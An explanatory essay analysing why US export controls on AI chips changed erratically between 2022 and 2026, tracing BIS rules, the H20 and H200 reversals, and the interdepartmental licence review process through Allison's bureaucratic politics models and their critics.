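# Conflict between US government departments as a cause of instability in AI risk policy

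## US controls on AI chips and the departments that run them

The United States restricts exports of the advanced computer chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). These chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Companies must get a government export licence before shipping the most powerful ones to China or some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the applications, and the four departments often disagree.

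Since October 2022 the government has tightened these rules, loosened them and tightened them again, sometimes within months and under the same president. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as expanding over the long run "in fits and starts".

The claim is that US controls on AI chips change erratically because the departments that share authority over them each pursue their own mission, and the rule in force reflects whichever department last got its way. If that is right, the rules will keep shifting under any president until someone changes how the departments share authority.

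### Why chips are a point of control

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from advanced chips in data centers. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are very hard to control because anyone who obtains them can copy them and send them abroad in seconds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier for governments to control. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) often takes thousands of specialized chips in one large data center, which draws so much power that it is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from particular buyers. Officials can also count them and measure their performance. Finally, only a few firms can design the best chips, fabricate them, or build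 the lithography machines that print their circuits, so rules on those firms cover nearly the whole market.

The same paper also describes the limits of these controls. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Some narrow models, for instance in military use, could be dangerous and need little compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips, route orders through third countries, or build their own supply chain. This last possibility has prolonged the policy dispute because it gives people who want looser rules a security argument as well as a commercial one. They can argue that if a ban on sales to China mainly helps Chinese chipmakers grow, American firms lose revenue and the United States loses its control over the supply.

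The controls are meant mostly to reduce risks from the acts of rival states. BIS stated that the 2022 and 2023 rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, has a longer list of concerns. It covers models that could help a government develop weapons of mass destruction or better conventional weapons, spy on or disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the term.) The list does not include models escaping their own developers' control. Export rules affect that risk only indirectly, by limiting who can assemble enough chips to train frontier models.

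### The 2018 Act and three instruments

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has long delegated part of that power to the President, formerly through statutes with expiry dates. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how Congress repeatedly let those statutes lapse and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. Controls on dual-use items rested entirely on those powers from 1994 to 2018, except for one ten-month period. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 ended this reliance on emergency powers. It has no expiry date and gives the President very wide discretion over what to control and how strictly.

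The Act's statement of purpose sets objectives that can conflict. Under the U.S. Code, the government is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and exports whose restriction would significantly further foreign policy. It is to do so only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. It must also keep evaluating how the controls affect American technological leadership and competitiveness, to avoid harming either. The government may use the authority only to further all these objectives together, and no clause ranks them. Officials who want to stop a sale and officials who want to permit it can therefore both cite the Act in good faith.

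The Secretary of Commerce is responsible for everyday export control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, the Secretary must require licences, prohibit unauthorized exports, monitor shipments, and keep one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy. In practice, these duties give the government three instruments.

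A general rule applies to every exporter at once. It sets which chips need a licence, for which destinations and uses, and the standard by which officials will judge applications. The strictest common standard short of a ban is a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse applications. Case-by-case review is milder. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement.

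A licence decision settles one application. BIS can also put a foreign firm on the Entity List, and from then on nobody may send that firm controlled goods without a licence, whatever the general rule for its country.

Departments can use one instrument to offset a decision made under another. Officials who lose an argument over a general rule may still recommend against individual licences, and a department that cannot get a strict rule may try to have the most worrying buyers listed. The published rules therefore show only part of how strict US policy is.

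### One order, from exporter to decision

Suppose an American chipmaker receives an order for 2,000 AI chips from a company that runs a data center in Malaysia. Each chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The chip rules measure power by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Each chip therefore scores 16,000, and the order totals 32 million.

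The chipmaker first checks the Commerce Control List, the official list of controlled items, and finds that its chip is powerful enough to be on it. Then it checks whether the destination requires a licence. Since November 19, 2026, chips of this class have needed one for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert the goods. If the buyer were a subsidiary of an American cloud company, the chipmaker could report the sale instead of getting a licence for the destination.

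If the Malaysian company had belonged to a Chinese parent, the sale would have needed a licence wherever the chips were going. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this rule in guidance dated May 31.

The chipmaker must also consider who will use the chips remotely, since a Chinese developer can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing anything. Under the November 2026 rule, a sale needs a licence if the seller knows that the data center will supply more than 12 million in total processing performance, equal to 750 of these imaginary chips, to companies based in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The seller would therefore need a licence if it knew that the buyer planned to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer. The rule doesn't require one if the buyer will rent them to a Chinese online shop for its product recommendations, because BIS exempted commercial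 recommender systems.

Before going further, the chipmaker screens every party to the deal against the Entity List. If any party is listed, the chipmaker needs a licence for that reason too. The list also affects firms outside the United States. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a bulletin from another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the listing of two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. After the listing, a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) needed a BIS licence to send those developers the chips it had made for them. Several departments sit on the End-User Review Committee, which votes on such listings.

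The Malaysian buyer is not on the list, but the chipmaker still needs a licence and applies to BIS. According to Fergusson and colleagues' account of the procedure, BIS has nine days to act on the application or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give a legal ground, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and can reach the President. BIS then approves the licence, denies it or returns the application without action.

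Approval can come with conditions. For the chips that BIS opened to case-by-case review in January 2026, the Federal Register text caps the maker's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS can send someone to check on a buyer before or after delivery, though it cannot do so often. According to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, BIS made 1,509 such checks worldwide in 2023, when it processed 37,943 licence applications.

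The controls also apply after delivery. If the Malaysian operator later starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, it must obtain a licence itself.

### Commerce and the three reviewing departments

BIS describes its mission as advancing national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, and promoting American technological leadership. It is a small agency for that mission. GAO counted 585 funded posts in fiscal year 2024, including 218 in Export Administration, which handles licences and writes rules. Export Administration had 217 posts in 2013. Over roughly the same period, licence applications rose by 53 percent and yearly additions to the Entity List by 151 percent.

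BIS's outside constituency is the exporters, who apply to it for licences, comment on its draft rules and feel its delays directly. The Reagan administration recognized the problem in 1985, when it separated export licensing from the office that promotes exports, but both functions stayed inside Commerce under the same Secretary. The Congressional Research Service (2020) found that BIS had over time dropped licence requirements for much of US technology trade with China, partly because the technologies had become widely available and partly "in response to business pressures". *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a more recent survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, recorded exporters' complaints that reviews take longer and that they can see less of where an application stands. The survey is good evidence of what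 BIS hears from the companies it deals with, though weak evidence of how well it protects security. BIS also has enforcement staff, including special agents with powers of investigation, who push it towards stricter control. Their posts grew from 171 to 247 between 2013 and 2024.

The Defense Technology Security Administration represents the Defense Department in licensing decisions. It gathers views from across the department, turns them into one recommendation on each licence, and argues for it when departments disagree. Its main concern is preserving the advantage of US forces over the forces that might get the technology. The armed services, which have the most at stake, are part of the department. Defense contractors are a less predictable constituency, since a firm that supplies the Pentagon may also want to sell abroad.

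The State Department runs its own licensing system for weapons, and it reviews licence applications made to Commerce for their effect on alliances, human rights and international agreements. It has no large domestic industry supporting it, and the pressure on it comes from foreign governments, some of which want chips and some of which Washington wants to recruit into parallel controls. The 2018 Act treats controls that several countries apply together as the most effective kind, which gives State a strong argument for patience. State's place in chip policy is less secure than its role in licence review might suggest, because the November 2026 rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the group of five after consulting the President's national security adviser instead of the Secretary of State.

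The Department of Energy takes part in the chip controls because of nuclear weapons. It authorizes exports of nuclear technology, maintains the US warhead stockpile and runs the national laboratories, whose scientists simulate nuclear explosions on supercomputers. This work gives it a good understanding of what a foreign weapons program could do with such computers. The interests it is most likely to represent are those of the laboratories and the nuclear industry.

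All three departments depend on BIS for the case file on each licence. Their officials told GAO that information on foreign buyers was spread across several systems, and that few of them had access to some of these. Defense also named seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the departments had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five of the cases and called the conditions repetitive or irrelevant to the transaction. Seven is a tiny number compared with the yearly caseload, and GAO did not find that any harm followed. The episode matters mainly because it shows that BIS has the final say on a licence's wording. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other departments before removing conditions. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and the recommendation is still open.

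### Treasury, the Trade Representative and the intelligence agencies

Treasury does not regularly take part in reviewing ordinary chip licences. It runs financial sanctions and shares with BIS the licensing of exports to sanctioned firms, so the two agencies often deal with the same foreign companies. Its role in chip controls has recently been much larger. In its press release announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. This is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation, and BIS could have been sharing credit or disowning the result.

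The US Trade Representative negotiates trade agreements for the President. Foreign governments that want chips can raise the subject in those talks, and Washington can offer access to chips or threaten to withhold it. A dispute over where chips end up can also turn into a dispute over tariffs, which the Trade Representative handles. In the November 2026 rule, BIS names import restrictions among the measures that Commerce will consider against countries that tolerate evasion.

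Intelligence agencies are involved because licensing decisions depend on facthat exporters often cannot know, such as whether a trading company in a third country is buying for a Chinese military institute. The Director of the Central Intelligence Agency is a non-voting member of the cabinet-level board that hears the hardest licence disputes. An intelligence liaison also works at the government's Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which can screen every licence application, according to Fergusson and colleagues.

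## How the chip rules changed from 2022 to 2026

Policy is unstable when the government keeps undoing its own decisions, not merely when it changes its rules often. Even a government with one constant aim would have to keep rewriting its chip rules, because chips improve every year and buyers find ways around controls.

### Reversals, updates and deadlock

A reversal undoes an earlier decision, while an update pursues the same aim in new circumstances. Suppose officials ban the sale of chips above a certain speed, and a manufacturer then releases a slightly slower chip that trains AI models almost as well. The officials would be updating the rule if they lowered the limit, but reversing it if they allowed sales of the faster chips while their reason for the ban still held.

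A new measure is an update if it neither permits a sale that the government had decided to block nor blocks one that it had decided to permit. A measure that does either is still an update if something has happened since the government's decision that would lead someone with the original aim to make the same change. Otherwise, it is a reversal.

The second question takes judgment, because officials nearly always present a change as a response to events. It helps to check whether the measure fits the reason they give. For example, if they say a chip is now too old to matter, they should relax the rule for every comparable buyer.

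Deadlock is a disagreement between departments that leaves in place the existing policy or the default outcome, which is whatever happens if they never decide. A list of rule changes can't show deadlock. For example, the State Department held up licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, delaying sales that the published rule already allowed officials to approve.

### Measuring a chip against the thresholds

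The first AI chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set BIS's main threshold by covering chips with a total processing performance (trillions of operations per second × bit length) of 4,800 or more. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS uses the top speed the manufacturer advertises, but excludes gains from sparsity, where the chip skips some zeros in a calculation.

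Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its H100 chip with sparsity, which doubles the speed. Without sparsity, the speed is 989.5 trillion, and multiplying that by 16 gives a score of 15,832. The H200 has the same speed and score but larger and faster memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a speed of 148 trillion operations per second and a score of 2,368.

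| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Position against the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 3,350 | More than three times the threshold |
| H200 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 4,800 | More than three times the threshold |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 4,000 | About half the threshold |

The H20 scores low on total processing performance, but it moves data to and from memory faster than the H100. That speed matters most when a company runs a finished model for its users, because the processor then spends much of its time waiting for data. The score doesn't include memory speed, so a chip can score low and still be very useful.

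Under its second condition, the 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The H100 could do so at 900, so Nvidia made a version called the H800 that was limited to 400. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence, even though its processor was as fast as the H100's.

BIS removed the link condition in its next major rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It kept 4,800 as the main threshold and added a test for smaller chips, which buyers could otherwise combine in large numbers. The test applied from a score of 1,600, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), and used performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Chips that scored below 2,400 needed a license at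 a density of 3.2 or more, and chips that scored 2,400 or above needed one at 1.6 or more. The H20 scored 2,368 and had an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density was 2.9 and it did not need a license under this test. It would have needed one if its score had been 32 points higher.

### Nine steps in four years

Between October 2022 and November 2026 the government took nine main steps on AI chips.

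| Date | Step | What it did | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | First AI chip rule | Required licences for advanced chips going to China, with a presumption of denial | Starting point |
| October 2023, in force November 17 | Revised chip rule | Dropped the link condition and covered more countries, as well as Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Update |
| January 15, 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | Required licences worldwide for the most powerful chips, with exceptions for close allies and small orders | Update |
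| April 2025 | H20 restriction | Required a licence to sell the H20 to China | Update |
| May 2025 | End of the AI Diffusion rule | BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule | Reversal at a change of president |
| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted | The government agreed to license H20 sales | Reversal within one presidency |
| December 8, 2025 and January 15, 2026 | H200 decision and rule | Replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips going to China | Reversal within one presidency |
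| May 31, 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad | Confirmed that sales to these firms still needed a licence | Clarification |
| November 19, 2026 | Rule on overseas data centers | Required licences for chips that would supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies remotely, and for five more countries | Update |

### Tightening under Biden

BIS wanted the 2022 rule to limit China's military power and hinder mass surveillance there. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and work by Americans in advanced Chinese chip factories.

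The 2023 rule kept these aims and closed gaps that had appeared in the first year. It extended the licence requirement to many countries that BIS already treated as security or missile risks, with a presumption of approval for most buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries. It also covered Chinese-owned firms in any country, because a subsidiary outside China could otherwise buy the chips that were banned from shipment to China. These changes count as updates under either question. Companies expected more updates, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg cited press reports that BIS would revise the rules at least once a year.

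BIS then made smaller updates. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. A month later, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip foundries new procedures for checking whose designs they were making.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion rule), published five days before President Biden left office, was much more ambitious. It required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country, and it controlled the unpublished weights (learned numerical settings) of certain advanced models. Exceptions removed much of the burden for favored buyers. Export Compliance Daily listed 18 favored places, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Another exception let a buyer in most other countries receive chips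 with up to 26.9 million in total processing performance each year, or about 1,700 H100s.

This was still an update, because BIS was pursuing the same aim by controlling exports to third countries through which chips could reach China. But its scale made a reversal more likely, because it affected dozens of governments that had never needed American permission to buy chips.

### Three reversals in 2025

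Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13 BIS, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. This was a reversal, because the new administration disagreed with the previous one about how to deal with the risk of diversion, which had not gone away in four months.

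The text of the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026 but kept some parts, including the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The removal completed the May 2025 reversal and does not count as a second one.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, without changing the published thresholds. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, features that the main measure left out. Nvidia had built the H20 to fit just under the limits, and the government had never deliberately decided that China should have this kind of chip. The restriction is therefore best treated as an update, even though it stopped sales that had been lawful the day before.

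In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. This reversed a decision made about three months earlier under the same president, even though the chip, the Chinese buyers and the military uses that BIS had worried about had not changed.

The H200 decision went further because the chip is far more powerful. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy it. BIS put the decision into effect with the January 2026 rule, which applies case-by-case review to chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the older H100 both fall well below these limits.

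Besides capping shipments to China, the rule sets demanding conditions. According to BIS, the exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The applicant must also name any remote users based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. JD Supra reported that the government wanted a 25 percent fee for allowing the sales. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that the government collects this money through a tariff on chips made in Taiwan, which it charges when they enter the United States for laboratory testing on their way to China.

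Officials described the decision as an update. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), agency head Jeffrey Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". This argument has some merit, because Nvidia had released a more powerful generation of chips, called Blackwell, and a fixed limit will eventually cover ordinary products.

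But the terms of the rule do not fit that reason well. BIS kept the presumption of denial for H200 sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. If the chip had become too old to matter, there would be little reason to treat a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia more strictly than one in Shanghai. The H200 was also not obsolete by Chinese standards. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers obtain just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The government had been keeping this level of computing power out of China, and it conditionally reversed that policy by letting some in.

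### Guidance and a new data center rule in 2026

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, addressed confusion left by the AI Diffusion rule. According to the guidance, the rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad, as it applied to the most powerful chips, into the same section as its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether it had also stopped enforcing the 2023 one.

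BIS said in its guidance that the license requirements for advanced chips had never changed, so by its account the guidance was neither a reversal nor an update. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving an ambiguity created by the end of the AI Diffusion rule. The episode shows how reversing one rule can make another unclear, even when nobody meant to change it.

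The November 2026 rule is harder to classify. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule narrows this position considerably without abandoning it. A data center can still rent computing power to a Chinese company without a licence if the amount stays within the rule's threshold, equivalent to about 758 H100s.

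Much had changed since 2009. Tang and Tran note that rented computing power had become good enough for frontier development. A supporter of the 2022 rule would have had good reason to add this control, so the control was an update.

The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries is harder to classify as an update or a reversal. The AI Diffusion rule would have required licences for exports to all five, but BIS waived it in May 2025 before exporters had to comply. Eighteen months later, BIS imposed a licence requirement on exports to these countries. This looks more like an update, because BIS had promised a replacement when it dropped the earlier rule and limited the new requirement to five countries instead of the whole world. But a Malaysian buyer might reasonably see it as a partial reversal.

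### Counting the reversals

Three of the nine steps were reversals. One came after a change of president, when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion rule. The other two, on the H20 and the H200, happened within a single presidency.

The H200 decision could count as a reversal of a predecessor's policy or of the president's own. The policy it undid began under Biden, and counting it as his gives two reversals of a predecessor and one of the president's own decision. But the Trump administration had applied the presumption of denial for more than ten months, and in April 2025 it had also restricted the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing performance. The December decision therefore changed the administration's own position as well as Biden's.

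The total rises to three reversals within one presidency if the licence requirement for the five countries counts as one, and to four if a rule on the Entity List is included. That rule, published on September 30, 2025, extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026. This count of chip rules excludes it because it covered goods of every kind. The count also excludes a draft rule that the administration withdrew in March 2026, because it had never taken effect.

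Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but all the reversals came after January 2025. In the 27 months before that, BIS made the rules steadily stricter, although the same four departments shared the licensing system. Anyone who attributes the reversals to shared authority therefore has to explain why it produced them only in the later period.

The reversals also did not change the core of the policy. Selling an H100 or H200 to China has required a licence since the controls first covered these chips, and the main performance threshold was still 4,800 in 2025. The government reversed its decisions on how officials should judge licence applications for particular chips and how far the controls should reach into third countries.

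### What the changes cost

The clearest figure is the $4.5 billion charge that Nvidia took on the H20 in the quarter that ended in April 2025, mainly for chips and materials it could no longer use. Nvidia also reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. The charge came from the restriction, which was an update, so an update can cost a company as much as a reversal. The later reversal added a different cost, because Nvidia had already started to wind down a product it could now sell again.

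The H200 decision allowed Nvidia to sell the chip, but the company could not plan its supply. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS, says Nvidia produced and shipped the chip on a stop-and-start basis because it did not know how many either government would let through. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, even though BIS was issuing licences. Howell opposes further restrictions and blames both governments, but he does not estimate how much money was lost.

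Official estimates cover very little of the burden of complying with the changing rules. In January 2026 BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total. Those hours cover filling in forms but leave out laboratory tests, customer screening and the cost of preparing for a rule that may change again.

Companies also complain that they get too little say in the rules and too little warning of them. In *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents firms that lose sales under such rules, objected that the Biden administration had written the AI Diffusion rule without formally consulting the industry. The lack of warning is partly deliberate. When companies asked for longer notice in 2023, BIS replied that delaying the first rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile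 equipment and parts.

The main problem for foreign governments was uncertainty. Poland, Switzerland and Israel were not among the 18 favored places in the AI Diffusion rule, and had four months to prepare for limits that BIS then dropped. Morrison Foerster found that from May 2025 it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid. This remained unclear until November 2026. Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies then had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to more chips.

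The harm to enforcement is the hardest to establish. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes concerns that companies had shipped Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore without licences while the status of the 2023 requirement was in doubt. It puts that period at nearly 18 months, but BIS's May 2025 announcement came only a little over 12 months before the guidance. It also gives no count of the chips. If the shipments took place, BIS now has to pursue sellers who can argue that its announcement misled them.

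## Bureaucratic politics, and when disagreement blocks or reverses a policy

The same departments shared authority both in the years when the chip rules were reversed and in the years when they were not. Conflict between departments can therefore explain the reversals only if it sometimes changes policy and sometimes prevents change.

Two theories help explain when disagreement between departments blocks a policy and when it reverses one. Bureaucratic politics is the theory that government decisions result from bargaining among officials whose positions reflect the departments they serve. Veto-player theory deals with how many people must agree before a policy can change. Under this theory, policy should become steadier as more departments gain the power to block a change, which raises a problem for the claim that shared authority makes the chip rules erratic.

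### Three explanations of one decision

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and about a week later President Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, gave three explanations for that choice in the article *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) and the book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

In Model I, the rational actor model, the analyst treats the government as one person with consistent aims, lists the options, works out the consequences of each, and shows why the chosen one served those aims best. Kennedy's advisers considered six options, from doing nothing to invading Cuba. On this account, they chose a blockade because it showed resolve without an attack and left the next move to the Soviet leader.

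Model II, the organizational process model, treats the government as a collection of large organizations that handle problems through routines prepared in advance. Leaders can only choose among those routines. When Kennedy's advisers asked about a limited air strike on the missiles, the Air Force offered a version of its existing plan for attacking Cuba. According to *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner 1972), an early critique of Allison, the plan involved some 500 bombing flights against about 40 known missile sites. The Air Force had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commanders would not promise that a small strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts found the following week that crews could not move the missiles quickly, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

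Model III, the bureaucratic politics model, explains a decision as the result of bargaining among individual officials, each with separate responsibilities, information and allies. In the Cuban missile crisis, the heads of the armed services wanted to attack Cuba. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, feared a nuclear war and argued for the blockade. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen sided with McNamara. President Kennedy trusted these three advisers most. Allison stressed that such bargaining often produces a result that none of the participants intended.

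Officials bargain through fixed procedures, which Allison called action channels. A channel determines which officials take part, when they join, and who carries out the decision. The channel for an export licence runs from BIS to the three reviewing departments. Officials at the Trade Representative's office are not part of that channel, so they must persuade someone who is or go to the White House.

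The best-known saying in this literature is "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that the position officials take on an issue depends on the post they hold. Two people with the same facts about a chip sale may recommend different things because one answers to exporters and the other to military commanders. Allison meant this as a tendency, and he also thought that officials bring personal convictions and old commitments to their posts.

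### What the models predict for an export licence

Suppose an American chipmaker applies to sell 5,000 H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company.

Under Model I, officials weigh what the chips would add to China's military and AI capabilities against the revenue from the sale and the risk that the buyer will turn to a Chinese supplier. They should then give the same answer to every similar application until the facts or the government's aims change. An analyst who sees a different answer would look for new information that explains it.

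Under Model II, the best predictor of how officials will handle this application is how they handled the last similar one. Each department checks what it has the staff and databases to check, and BIS attaches its usual conditions. Officials cope badly with transactions that don't fit their categories, as when Chinese developers began renting chips abroad while the rules still dealt mainly with shipments. Model II predicts slow reviews and small changes, so it does not easily explain a sudden reversal.

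Under Model III, the outcome depends on who takes part and how much influence each has at the time. Defense might withdraw its objection if the buyer gets 2,000 chips and accepts inspections, a deal that neither Defense nor Commerce had proposed. Two identical applications could end differently because a senior official resigned in between, or because State needed Defense's support on another matter.

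Real cases are harder to assign to one model. The government reversed its H20 restriction after about three months, which is very quick for a change of routine. Model I could explain the reversal if Washington had gained something in return, for instance in trade talks with China, and Model III could explain it if officials who favored sales had gained influence. But the public record would look the same if the president had simply changed his mind, so the right explanation can't be determined from the dates alone.

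### What officials defend

To use Model III, an analyst has to know what the officials in each department want. Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, gave the fullest account in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He argued that career officials come to believe that what is good for their organization is good for national security. They care most about its "essence", their shared view of its main mission and the capabilities it needs. They also defend its budget, its morale and its freedom to run its own affairs, and will often accept less money in return for more control. They put much less effort into tasks outside the essence.

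If Halperin was right, departments will fight over who decides as well as over how strict to be. BIS officials might resist a licence condition that Defense wants, even a harmless one, because they regard the wording of licences as their job. BIS's removal of agreed conditions from a handful of licences may be an example, but its explanation that the conditions were repetitive or irrelevant fits the facts equally well.

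Halperin's account also implies that departments will fight harder on some cases than others. We would expect Energy officials to press their view when a buyer could use the chips to simulate nuclear explosions, and to give way when the buyer is a film studio. So we can't tell from a department's preferred policy how much its officials would give up to get it.

### Can the president simply overrule them?

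Krasner thought that Allison's bargaining model neglected the president's power. The model takes the officials and their preferences as given, but the president appoints the heads of departments, generally picks people who share his values, and can dismiss them. He also decides whose advice to hear. Robert Kennedy's post did not entitle him to a role in the Cuban missile crisis, but he took part because his brother wanted him there. When the president's advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base in Cuba after the loss of an American plane, President Kennedy overruled them.

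Officials also often took positions one would not expect from their departments. McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, opposed the air strike. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, he argued for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military.

Krasner also re-examined some of Allison's evidence. Ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, and Allison blamed a quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA over who should fly it. By Krasner's count, the quarrel accounted for five days, and engine failure and bad weather for the rest. He also objected on democratic grounds that if nobody can control the bureaucracy, voters have no reason to hold a president responsible for what the government does, and presidents have a ready excuse for failure.

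Robert Art argued in 1973 that a president whose senior advisers are split has "considerable leeway" to do what he wants (quoted in Bendor and Hammond, *Rethinking Allison's Models*, 1992). Conflict between Commerce and Defense over chips may therefore increase the president's freedom, because he can point to a department that recommended whichever option he chooses.

The main reply is that no president has time for everything. Krasner accepted that bureaucratic interests can be decisive when the president pays no attention, and that some options never reach him. He also found Allison more convincing on how officials carry out decisions than on how they make them. Kennedy followed the blockade of Cuba closely and ordered the Navy to move it closer, from 800 miles to 500, but the ships may not have done so.

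A later study, *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War* (Monten and Bennett, 2010), supports a division of this kind. It found that presidents were strongest in setting the agenda, choosing among options and handling crises. Bureaucratic politics best explained what mid-level career officials did and how they drew up the options.

A president can attend to very few of the licence applications that BIS processes each year, so bargaining probably shapes most licences and much of the detail in the rules. But Trump himself announced the decision to sell H200s to China. The officials who prepared the options may still have influenced that decision, but Krasner's argument is strongest in cases like this.

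### Problems with the models

Bendor and Hammond admired Allison's method of comparing explanations but found the models too loosely specified to test properly. They could not tell whether Models II and III were separate theories, since both involve many officials with conflicting goals and limited information. Model III also covers personality, skill, friendships, deadlines and misunderstandings. A theory with so many variables can fit almost any outcome, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

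They also thought that Allison had neglected hierarchy. If a president can dismiss an official, it isn't obvious why he would bargain with that official. They suggested that the official may have allies in Congress, or may know something that the president doesn't. Neither is true in every dispute, so a researcher who wants to explain a chip decision by bargaining should be able to say what the losing department could have done to the president.

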